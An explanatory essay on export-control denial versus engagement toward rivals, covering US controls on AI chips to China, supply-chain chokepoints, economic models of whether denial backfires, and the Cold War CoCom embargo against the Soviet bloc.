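# Denial and engagement as strategies toward a rival's advanced technology

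## What do denial and engagement mean?

Denial is a policy of keeping a rival from obtaining goods, services or knowledge it needs for a technology. Engagement is a policy of dealing with the rival through trade, technical exchange or negotiation. The United States and its allies practised denial against the Soviet bloc from 1949 until 1994, through a committee in Paris that negotiated lists of banned technologies. The United States has also practised denial against China since Donald Trump's first term, while continuing to trade with it. It first cut off particular companies, such as the telecommunications firm Huawei, and in October 2022 it restricted exports of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, along with some of the equipment used to make them.

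The usual tool of denial is an export control, a rule that forbids a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

A state can withhold services as well as finished goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of the Cold War embargo with the present controls on China, describes how the second Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict maintenance by staff of Tokyo Electron and ASML, two makers of chip-factory equipment, on their companies' machines in Chinese plants. Computing power, or compute, can also be a service. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law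 firm WilmerHale, explains that remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting them, so the customer never receives a chip. A ban on shipping chips to China therefore left it unsettled whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country.

The forms of engagement differ in what the rival gains. Trade gives it goods or money, while technical exchange, in which specialists share methods or findings, gives it knowledge. Negotiation produces commitments, which may not reduce either side's capability. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described all three in a speech in New York on 10 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he spoke of a board to settle tariff cuts on 30 billion dollars of non-sensitive goods in each direction (trade).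 He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced AI models before release (technical exchange), and he described a direct channel through which each government would alert the other to serious AI incidents (a negotiated commitment). The AI items belonged to a bilateral dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) had reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November.

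Five days after the speech, BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced American chips, and said that Bessent's own department and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, held talks in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

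So one government, and in part one department, both denied and engaged within the same ten days. A state must either allow or refuse the sale of any single item, such as a given chip, but it can mix denial and trade across a whole relationship. Most of the practical argument is about which items to deny and which to trade.

### Five aims of denial

The simplest aim of denial is to keep a weapon out of a rival's hands altogether. After the Soviet Union dissolved, American export controls gave priority to blocking the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Whether such controls succeed is close to a yes-or-no question. Success is harder to achieve and to judge with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications.

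Delay is a more modest aim. The state accepts that the rival will eventually get the technology and tries to make getting it slower or more expensive. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thinks that even the most effective controls on China can only "throw sand in the gears", a phrase that *Hard Then, Harder Now* repeats with approval. Delay helps only if the state uses the time, for example to build defences or move further ahead.

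Two more aims concern the gap between the rivals. A state may want a lead of a fixed size, in which case it sells the rival only technology that is at least a set distance behind its own best, and raises that limit as its best improves. Or it may want the largest lead it can get, however far ahead it already is.

Finally, a state may restrict a sale so that it can later lift the restriction in exchange for a concession. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Beijing banned exports to the United States of critical minerals including gallium, germanium and antimony, then suspended the ban until late November 2026. Beijing can offer to extend the suspension or threaten to let it lapse. But this aim is hard to combine with the others, because a bargaining chip has to be something the state is willing to give up. A government that has told its allies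 and companies that a control is vital to security will have trouble explaining why it traded the control for a tariff cut.

Whether denial has succeeded depends on its aim. Suppose a rival obtains a chip five years late, and the chip is two generations behind the best. Denial has delayed the rival and preserved a modest fixed lead. But if the older chip is good enough for the weapon that worried the denying state, denial has failed to keep the rival from getting what it needed for that weapon. *Hard Then, Harder Now* uses this point to argue against thinking in terms of leads at all, because Soviet technology trailed American technology from the 1970s on, yet the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival.

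### From a sliding scale to the largest possible lead

In the 2000s and 2010s, after China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States tried to keep its technological lead through what Kilcrease, in *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*, calls a "run faster" strategy. Its export controls followed a matching principle, the "sliding scale", which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, publicly abandoned on 16 September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) explained that the sliding scale had required the United States to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic chips, which process data, and memory chips, which store it. The United States introduced broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment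 three weeks later.

Suppose a new chip generation arrives every two years and doubles performance. A rule of "two generations behind" then always lets the rival buy chips with a quarter of the best performance. If the state instead freezes the limit at today's level, the best chip on sale to the rival has a quarter of frontier performance now, a sixteenth in four years and a sixty-fourth in eight. The gap keeps widening until the rival's own factories can make chips better than the frozen limit allows. After that, the gap depends on the quality of the rival's industry, and the control on finished chips has little effect.

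Sullivan's reason for the change was that a few technologies act as "force multipliers" for all the others. He also pointed to the restrictions on Russia earlier that year, which he claimed had driven it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as prevent transfers. The older sliding-scale principle has not disappeared, though. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), Trump came close to it in November 2026 when he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

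A government that practices denial must decide how many technologies to guard as well as how far ahead to stay. The slogan "small yard, high fence" calls for strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary commerce in everything else. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) traces the idea to the think-tank researcher Samm Sacks in 2019. It became the Biden administration's standard description of its policy. Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, used it to answer Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade". He noted that trade between the two countries had set a record the year before, and he called for open lines of communication even while they competed. The slogan thus combines denial with two kinds of engagement, trade and negotiation.

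Analysts dispute whether the yard can stay small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) sees a conflict between the policy's two goals, to bring about a fundamental shift in technology competition and to avoid upending the world economic order, and found the administration falling short on both. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* argues that the controls have spread from a narrow set of technologies to large parts of the chip and computing industries. The technology partly explains this spread. When civilian and military users need the same chips, and the ability to make chips matters more than any one shipment, each control gives officials a reason to add another.

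### How an AI chip reaches its user

An AI chip passes through many firms, usually in several countries, before anyone can train a model on it. First, engineers at a company such as Nvidia in California or Huawei in China design the chip, working out how to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. They depend on specialised software for this, most of which comes from a few largely American suppliers.

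The designer then sends the plan to a fabricator. Most designers own no factories, and for the most advanced chips they rely mainly on one contract manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Its plants build the circuits up in layers on discs of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the disc, and the shorter the wavelength of the light, the finer the pattern it can print in one exposure. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. A factory without them can come closer to these patterns by exposing the same layer several times with an older machine, but it then makes chips more slowly and spoils more of them.

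AI chips need high-bandwidth memory so that the processor is not left idle waiting for data. This memory consists of stacked chips mounted right beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Packaging firms join the processor and memory into one unit and test it. Other companies install the units in servers, and operators fill data centres with thousands of servers, linked so that they can work on one model together. The operator may use the compute itself or rent it to customers anywhere.

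A chokepoint is a key input that only one or a few suppliers can make, which lets them cut others off. A key input is one that the technology cannot do without and that is hard to replace. The chokepoints are mostly early in the supply chain, in extreme ultraviolet lithography, leading-edge fabrication, high-bandwidth memory and, to a lesser degree, design software. Server assembly and data centres are not chokepoints, because many firms in many countries can do that work. They still matter to denial because chips go there after export, and Chinese customers can then reach them by smuggling or renting.

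No one country controls all of these chokepoints. In 2023 Sullivan put the American share of world chip manufacturing at only around 10 per cent, but Washington's reach extends further because foreign factories use American design software and machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that this let the controls affect exports to China from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as from the United States. China has its own chokepoint earlier in the supply chain, since by Sullivan's figure it processes more than 80 per cent of the world's critical minerals. This gives its suspended export ban bargaining value.

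### Backfire and the counterfactual

A rival that loses a foreign input may replace it with one made at home, which economists call import substitution. Denial backfires if it also leaves the rival stronger at a stated date than it would otherwise have been.

The date is part of the definition because one policy can succeed at first and backfire later. In an invented example, a rival's total compute, counting both imported and home-made chips, would be 100 units after three years and 300 after ten without denial. With denial it is 40 after three years, because imports have stopped, and 350 after ten, because the rival's own factories have grown. Denial worked if the decisive contest falls in year three and backfired if it falls in year ten. Growth in the rival's chip industry is therefore no proof of backfire. In year three the rival might be making several times as many chips at home as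 it would have without denial, and still have less than half the compute it would have had.

The definition compares what happened under the policy with what would have happened without it, rather than with the rival's past. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Huawei as having "roared back, arguably stronger" after the American restrictions. Even if Huawei is stronger than it was before them, whether they backfired depends on how it would have fared had it kept its American suppliers. Huawei was already growing quickly and might have grown more.

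Comparing affected firms with unaffected ones helps, but it can mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. CSIS sorted 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries by whether the controls of October 2022 had affected them. Over the next two years, the affected firms raised research spending by 68 per cent compared with the previous two years, and the unaffected firms by 27 per cent. This is a rough form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. The AI boom is a likelier explanation for the gap than the loss of Chinese customers pushing firms to innovate more. CSIS itself suggests that the controls fell on the firms selling into the boom, and that the boom paid for their research. The unaffected firms were therefore not similar enough to show what would have happened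 without the controls.

It is even harder to reconstruct what China would have done without the controls, because they may not have been what started its drive for self-reliance. Programmable Mutter's newsletter post *Why China is going it alone on technology* describes research that used Chinese government newspapers to track how phrases about technological risk spread from one part of the state to another. The researchers conclude that China plausibly came to realise how vulnerable it was to the United States. If the possibility of a cut-off was enough to cause that realisation, much of the drive would have happened without the later controls, which deserve neither credit nor blame for it. If it took actual cut-offs, the drive is an effect of denial, and any strength China gains from it is part of denial's backfire.

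## How can withholding an input slow a rival, or speed it up?

Denial slows a rival by taking away something it was using. It can also speed up the rival's efforts to replace what it lost, by making replacement more profitable for its firms and more urgent for its government. The loss usually comes at once, while replacement takes years. Neither effect occurs unless a state can cut the rival off.

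### Why some states can cut others off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) gave an influential account of this power in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argue that global business networks tend to concentrate because newcomers join where most others already are. A bank uses the payment-messaging service that other banks use, and each new member makes the service harder to leave. Companies build these hubs for efficiency rather than coercion, but a government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or bar others from using it (the "chokepoint effect"). Weaponised interdependence means using such a position to gain an advantage over other states.

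The government also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running the hub. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. On the internet, American agencies collected vast amounts of data from American companies but had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off. Export controls give the United States that legal power over chips.

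This power has limits. The world oil market has so many sellers that no government can control it from a single point. A state that fears being cut off from a network may also leave before that happens. When the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government apparently began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman expect networks to last in the short to medium term, but to break down once staying in them is worse for states than leaving. They do not predict when that will happen, which a government would need to know to decide whether to use a chokepoint now or save it.

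### What the rival loses

The most direct harm to a rival is losing the input itself, and the size of that harm depends on who else sells a substitute. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) matches American measures against China with monthly trade figures. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose, which suggests that other sellers filled part of the gap. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026), a review of research on multinational companies, concludes that controls can work when supply is concentrated and the target cannot yet develop a substitute.

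The rival also loses knowledge that travels with trade. Codified knowledge is contained in machines, designs and documents, which a skilled buyer can study. Tacit knowledge is learned through experience and passed on mainly by working together. Organisational knowledge, such as a firm's routines and supplier relationships, usually comes with ownership or partnership. A ban on goods directly blocks only codified knowledge, but some tacit knowledge is lost too, because a foreign maker's technicians stop visiting when its machines stop arriving. Studies that Alfaro and colleagues review suggest that these losses can be large. Productivity in Indonesian factories rose by 13.5 per cent in the three years after foreign companies bought them, and another study found that such gains reversed when foreign owners sold.

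How much knowledge a rival loses when an input is withheld depends on the input. A data-centre operator learns little about making chips by buying finished ones, but a chipmaker that buys a lithography machine, and has the manufacturer's staff on site to keep it running, learns a good deal about production. Withholding machines and maintenance should therefore deprive a rival of more knowledge than withholding chips.

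Finally, withholding an input raises a rival's costs even if the rival still gets it. Its companies may pay smugglers and middlemen, or run older chips that use more electricity for the same work. Its engineers may spend years recreating a tool that a foreign company already sells instead of developing anything new.

### What pushes the rival forward

When customers can buy better foreign chips, most of them do, so domestic manufacturers have few orders, little income and few reports of faults to learn from. Once the foreign chips are withheld, customers must buy domestic ones or do without, and domestic manufacturers get orders they could not otherwise have won. Governments have long used tariffs to protect their own young industries in this way, but here a foreign government provides the protection.

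The orders matter because production costs in many industries fall as manufacturers gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. When the denying state's own companies lose customers, they gain less of that experience. Alfaro and colleagues cite work by Kim, who found that American firms shut out of a market in such an industry improve more slowly and may fall behind competitors that can still sell there.

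Customers in the rival country also rewrite software, retrain staff and redesign products around the domestic chip. If the denying state later lifted its ban, they would have to pay to switch back, and they would remember that their supply had been cut off. A supplier can therefore permanently lose customers because of a ban that delays the rival's technology by only a few years.

Withholding an input also makes research on substitutes more profitable. A copy of a cheap, plentiful foreign part earns little, but once the part is scarce, even a mediocre replacement is worth a lot. Firms then direct their research towards using less of the scarce input or making it themselves, which economists call directed technical change. According to Alfaro and colleagues, China's limits on rare earth exports led to more research worldwide on doing without them. They also cite a study in which Chinese firms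 affected by a 2007 American rule raised their research spending by about half.

Firms may hesitate to spend ten years and billions of dollars copying a withheld product if the foreign supplier might return and undercut them. A government that sees dependence as a danger can pay for the work anyway and order public bodies to buy the result.

A captive market helps a rival only if one of its own producers can already make a usable product, and research money helps only if the country has the scientists and tools to use it. The effect of denial therefore depends on which items a state withholds. If it bans exports of finished chips but keeps selling chipmaking machines, the rival's chipmakers gain customers and can still expand. If it also bans the machines, they gain the same customers but have trouble serving them.

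### Threats, warnings and stockpiles

Substitution can start before anyone blocks a shipment. Suppose a company would lose 100 million dollars if its foreign supplier were cut off, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of this each year. It should be willing to pay up to 10 million dollars a year for a second source. If a threat raises that estimate to 30 per cent, it should be willing to pay up to 30 million, even though the supplier is still delivering everything the company orders.

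A threat to withhold an input therefore sets off some of the forces that speed a rival up, but takes nothing away from it. The rival can keep using the foreign input, and learning from it, while it builds a replacement. For a government that wants delay, a long period of threats may be worse than a sudden ban or no ban at all. A government that wants a concession may accept this drawback, but the threat weakens with every year the rival has to prepare.

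A rival can stockpile between the first sign of a rule and the day it takes effect. This works well for goods that keep, such as chips and machines, but poorly for chemicals with a short shelf life, and not at all for maintenance visits. A state can shorten this period by acting suddenly and alone, but then suppliers in other countries may fill the rival's orders. If it spends months persuading allies to join, the rival will probably learn of the plan.

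### An invented example, year by year

The figures in this example are invented. In the year before denial begins, a rival buys 100 units of an input abroad and makes 5 at home. If trade stays free, it keeps buying 100 units a year, and its home output grows by 20 per cent a year, reaching 6 units in year 1. Under denial, leakage still brings in 10 units a year, but home output grows by 60 per cent a year, reaching 8 units in year 1, because the home industry has a captive market and state money. The last column changes one assumption, explained below.

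| Year | Free trade: supply that year | Denial: supply that year | Free trade: total so far | Denial: total so far | Free trade if home output grows 40%: supply that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 18 | 106 | 18 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | 23 | 213 | 41 | 110 |
| 3 | 109 | 30 | 322 | 71 | 114 |
| 4 | 110 | 43 | 432 | 114 | 119 |
| 5 | 112 | 62 | 545 | 176 | 127 |
| 6 | 115 | 94 | 660 | 270 | 138 |
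| 7 | 118 | 144 | 777 | 415 | 153 |
| 8 | 121 | 225 | 899 | 639 | 174 |
| 9 | 126 | 354 | 1,025 | 993 | 203 |
| 10 | 131 | 560 | 1,156 | 1,553 | 245 |

Under denial, the rival gets 18 units in year 1 instead of the 106 it would get with free trade. In year 6 its home industry makes more than five times what it would have made otherwise, but the rival still has fewer units. Its yearly supply under denial overtakes its free-trade supply in year 7. If the units last for years and the rival can use them together, the cumulative total matters more, and that doesn't overtake the free-trade total until year 10.

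Whether denial worked depends on what the rival wants to do with the units. A project that needs 300 units in total would be possible in year 3 with free trade but not until year 7 under denial. A project that needs 1,500 would be possible in year 10 under denial, three years earlier than the year 13 date with free trade.

The last column shows the case where the rival's government was already set on self-reliance, so that home output would have grown by 40 per cent a year even with free trade. Yearly supply under denial then overtakes supply under free trade in year 8 instead of year 7. The cumulative total still overtakes in year 10, but by 64 units instead of 397. An analyst in year 7 would see the rival with 144 units in either case, and could not tell from any count that year whether free trade would have given it 118 or 153. Denial has backfired by then if the answer is 118, but is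 still holding the rival back if it is 153.

Other assumptions matter as much. The example fixes imports at 100 units a year, although a growing rival would probably buy more. If its purchases also grew by 20 per cent a year, yearly supply under denial would not overtake yearly supply under free trade until year 11. Stockpiling an extra 100 units in the year before the rule, however, would more than cover the first year's shortfall of 88, and cumulative supply under denial would overtake sooner, in year 9. Growth of 60 per cent a year can't continue indefinitely, and if it slowed before year 7 the rival might never catch up with the free-trade path.

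### What makes new suppliers enter

The example assumes its growth rates, whereas formal models are meant to derive such outcomes from firms' choices. *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) studies a 2019 dispute in which Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. In the model, one leading supplier sells a material to two competing manufacturers. Two less advanced suppliers could also sell it, but only after spending money to improve their product. A manufacturer would also have to spend money to adapt its production line to a poorer material.

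Less advanced suppliers normally stay out of the market. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them must spend 50 to improve its product and that the manufacturer needs 10 units a year. The leader can undercut any price the supplier asks, so the supplier never earns back the 50. The manufacturer can use the possibility of switching to get a lower price from the leader, but it doesn't switch. Once the leader's government bans sales to the manufacturer, the leader can no longer undercut the supplier. During a one-year ban, the supplier can charge 5 a unit and recover its whole investment.

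By the time the government lifts the ban, the newcomer has spent the money to enter and has no reason to leave. The leader loses its profits from the sanctioned manufacturer and some of its profits from the other manufacturer, which can now buy from the newcomer too. In the model, the leader always ends up worse off, and the sanctioned manufacturer ends up better off if the newcomers were close enough in quality before the ban. A longer ban can make this worse for the denying state, because a newcomer with two years to recover its entry cost of 50 can charge 2.5 a unit, and suppliers too weak to enter during a short ban may enter during a long one.

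Park uses this result to criticise the theory of weaponised interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept as a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". Park replies that a ban can bring in new suppliers, so the system is not contained.

The result depends on other suppliers being able to enter the market. If none is near the required quality, as may be the case for ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the manufacturer goes without. The result also fails if potential suppliers cooperate with the leader or their governments join the ban. The sanctioned manufacturer then loses all its profits while the ban lasts. But the denying state must win over nearly every potential supplier, and those companies have the most to gain by selling.

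Park discusses economies of scale outside the formal model. They protect the leader as long as it can take every order, but a ban gives newcomers time to grow to an efficient size. He also concedes that in reality a technically superior leader would eventually drive the newcomers out again, so the damage to the leader may not be permanent.

### How trade policy affects research abroad

Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, ask how a government would use taxes and subsidies to influence research in another country. In their model, people choose between producing goods and looking for better ways to make them, and the number who choose research depends on the profits they expect from it. A government can therefore discourage foreign research by reducing those profits.

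A government that can commit to a long-term plan taxes its exports so that goods abroad are expensive now and relatively cheap later. This lowers the expected profits from research and raises interest rates abroad, so foreign workers move from research into production. A government that can't commit would always be tempted to raise the export tax again the following year, so nobody would believe its plan. It does better to subsidise its own research, which also leads the other country to innovate less and produce more.

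When the model has several industries, the government also sets higher tariffs on imports in the industries where its own country is strongest. Foreign firms in those industries then sell less and do less research. There is some evidence for this effect. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that greater exposure to American import tariffs lowered Chinese patent filings.

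The evidence on tariffs doesn't apply to embargoes, because a tariff takes customers away from the rival's industry, while an embargo on an input gives it new ones. Closing the American market to Chinese chips should discourage Chinese chip research, but stopping American chip exports to China may encourage it.

The model's main weakness for this question is that it assumes a passive foreign government. Bai and colleagues report that when that government can retaliate with its own tariffs, both countries lose but the basic mechanism still holds. A government that funds research directly is a different problem, because its researchers no longer depend on expected profits. Bai and colleagues note that Chinese measures to raise demand for domestic products and reward research "soared" alongside American restrictions. Their main analysis also leaves out knowledge that spreads through trade.

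### When both countries lose technology

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, put that knowledge at the centre of their model. Without its industries and constants, their main equation is:

new technology in country *n* = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢₙ)^ν × *I*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢₙ is the share of country *n*'s purchases that come from country *i*, which can be *n* itself, and *I*ᵢ is the number of new ideas found in country *i*. The exponent ν measures how strongly ideas follow trade. Denial lowers the share the rival buys from the denying state. It also changes how many ideas each country finds, because it shelters the rival's firms from competition and takes customers from the denying state's firms.

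To estimate ν, Ma and colleagues measured how often patents in one country cite patents in another. They used only changes in trade caused by something other than the flow of knowledge, such as cheaper air freight. Their main estimate is 0.307, which means that 10 per cent more trade raises citations by about 3 per cent.

In the simplest version of the model, two identical countries trade without transport costs, and one taxes its exports to the other. Suppose buyers respond to price with an elasticity of 6, the taxed industry accounts for a fifth of spending, and the exponent for the productivity of research is 0.9. A 1 per cent tax then raises research in the targeted country by about 1.6 per cent and lowers it in the taxing country by about 2 per cent. Technology falls by about 0.2 per cent in both countries, because each draws equally on ideas from both. The conclusion that denial holds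 the rival back depends on ideas crossing borders. If they did not, the target's technology would rise and the taxing country's would fall, so the tax would backfire.

Ma and colleagues then applied the full model to American controls, which they represented as a 30 per cent tax on exports to China in six dual-use industries. In the model, China's real income fell by 0.39 per cent and America's by 0.06 per cent. Chinese technology fell by 2.2 per cent in computers and electronics, which includes chips. Chinese research rose in chemicals, machinery and especially transport equipment, but it fell by 1.2 per cent in computers and electronics, the industry at the centre of the dispute, where critics of the controls expect a surge. In a later version of the paper, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) again conclude that the controls slow technical progress in both countries, through lost knowledge in China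 and less research in America.

The best policy in the model depends on the American government's goal. If the government cares only about American income, it should subsidise exports to China, by 65 per cent in computers and electronics, and both countries gain. If it also wants to lower Chinese income, it should tax exports so heavily that they stop. The subsidy result requires American research in computers and electronics to rise by 375 per cent, so it is better read as a guide to the direction of policy than as a forecast.

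The finding that China loses technology could reverse under different assumptions. The experiment studies a tax, which is milder than a ban because goods still cross the border and the taxing government collects revenue. It also leaves out two of the main forces behind backfire: Chinese state spending in response, and efficiency gains that firms make simply by producing more. In the model's long run, technology grows at the same rate in every country, so denial can lower or raise the level of China's technology but can't permanently change how fast it grows. The crossings in the invented example come from a difference in growth rates, 60 per cent against 20, that lasts for at least seven years, and the model rules out such a difference in the long run. Whether denial of chips backfires therefore depends heavily on how long a sheltered industry can keep growing faster than it would have grown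 with foreign competition.

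## What did the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc achieve?

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted more than four decades, long enough for a rival both to suffer from losing an input and to build its own supply. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was still years behind the West in microelectronics, but this does not prove that denial worked. Soviet spies and buyers had by then obtained much of the technology the West had tried to withhold, and Soviet industry also lagged in fields where Western firms sold freely.

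### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months. Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement that members probably never put in writing. It had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. At first, American aid kept members cooperating. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost 6.3 billion dollars in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The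 US Battle Act allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that exported banned goods, but Washington never did.

CoCom kept three lists. Members rarely argued about the munitions and atomic energy lists. The third covered dual-use industrial goods, such as computers and jet engines. Members agreed not to sell some of these, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to sell the rest only if they monitored how the buyer used them. Every decision had to be unanimous. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), an unclassified note from the early 1980s that the agency released in 2008, points out that unanimity strengthened the controls when members agreed but gave each a veto when they did not.

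A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception at CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and refused 31, of which the United States had objected to 30. Yet American exporters accounted for 419 of the requests, because American firms led the world in computers, which made up 63 per cent of approved sales by value. The system also depended on honesty, since CoCom learned of a sale only if the exporter told its government and the government told CoCom.

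### Did the lists keep growing?

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, draws three lessons from this history: control lists grow and enforcement weakens, the target gets key technologies anyway, and the partners quarrel.

They give several reasons why control lists grow. Civilian industry supports military power, so officials can find a military reason to control almost any advanced product. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Pentagon-sponsored study, recommended controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products. It even recommended controls on computers for ordinary commercial use, because they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. Presidents also use controls to punish a rival's behaviour, and politicians gain by exposing sales that helped the enemy. Some of the Soviet units that invaded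 Afghanistan in 1979 used trucks from a plant with Western equipment, and American politicians were outraged that Washington had allowed the plant to receive it.

According to an estimate reported in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, CoCom's own list grew from 86 embargoed items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members then cut it to 118 by July 1958, and it stood at 149 in March 1976. These counts are crude, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole class of them, and they leave out the separate American list, which was always longer. But they suggest that CoCom's list grew after a shock and shrank when tension eased.

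Enforcement also weakened while the list was fairly short. Members approved exceptions worth 11 million dollars in 1967 and 214 million in 1977, a far larger rise than inflation can explain. The CIA note attributes the loosening before 1979 to three causes other than an overlong list: members' wish to trade during détente, new suppliers outside CoCom, and the Soviet Union's growing ability to make the items itself.

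Although the controls weakened at times, they could still tighten after thirty years when CoCom's members felt threatened. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to a National Academies report on export controls, the United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy. The same report describes CoCom's "rejuvenation" in the years after 1980.

### What got through

The Soviet Union worked hard to get around the embargo. In 1963 its intelligence service, the KGB, set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology, including the means to make integrated circuits. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worked on this around the world, some sixty of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. They placed people in Western companies, bribed customs officials and set up dummy firms. Some Western companies helped willingly, and firms based in the United States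 and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

Soviet chipmakers tried to reverse engineer and copy the Western technology they obtained. Chris Miller, the chip historian, argues that this strategy kept them behind, because by the time they had copied a Western plant and equipped it, Western companies had moved on. If, for illustration, copying a design took six years and a new generation appeared every two, the copy would be three generations old when it first worked. Stealing designs sooner would shorten the lag, but a country that only copies cannot take the lead.

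The embargo's own members also created gaps in it. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but Sperry-Univac lost the contract to a firm from France, another CoCom member.

In the best-known breach, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, sold computer-controlled milling machines to Soviet buyers. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. American analysts noticed the propellers in 1987, and an investigation traced them to the sale. Toshiba had earlier refused Soviet requests, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government excused those sales by saying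 that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* reports that the machines cost $17 million, while American estimates of the damage reached $30 billion. The $30 billion figure rested mainly on the claim, which Merton calls hyperbolic, that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. He concludes that nobody knows how much damage the sale did.

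The case is evidence against the embargo as a way to deny a rival a capability completely, because one sale was enough to provide it. It also suggests that the embargo had been withholding something valuable, since the Soviet navy would hardly have needed the machines if Soviet factories could make equally good ones. How much a leak matters depends on the item, since a milling machine can make propellers for years after the sale, while a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power.

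### What the CIA and OTA could measure

American agencies could count what the Soviet Union bought and estimate what it stole, but they struggled to measure what it gained. James Noren, a CIA economist whom Merton cites, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls. The United States often failed to persuade its allies to cooperate, and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc. Noren also acknowledged that the agency had trouble measuring illicit transfers, despite strong demand in Washington for such figures.

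OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), which contains the chapter on CoCom, similarly reported that most observers agreed Western technology had helped the Soviet military, but that there was "no agreement" on how much. To judge one sale, an analyst had to know what the item could do, whether the buyer could use it, what else the buyer had acquired and what the buyer intended. Some of that was guesswork, so OTA thought a conclusive answer "probably impossible". The government had also never set out what balance of forces it wanted, so officials had no agreed standard for success.

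Estimates of the American lead show how rough the measurements were.

| Date of estimate | Source | American lead | Role of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work | 2 to 5 years in electronics | Contributed to the lead |
| 1985 | Defense Department, using documents from a KGB insider | 10 to 12 years in microelectronics in the mid-1970s, 4 to 6 by the mid-1980s | Soviet acquisitions had overcome them and cut the lead |
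| 1986 | CIA | 8 to 9 years in semiconductors | "Possibly" a factor, less important than poor Soviet management |

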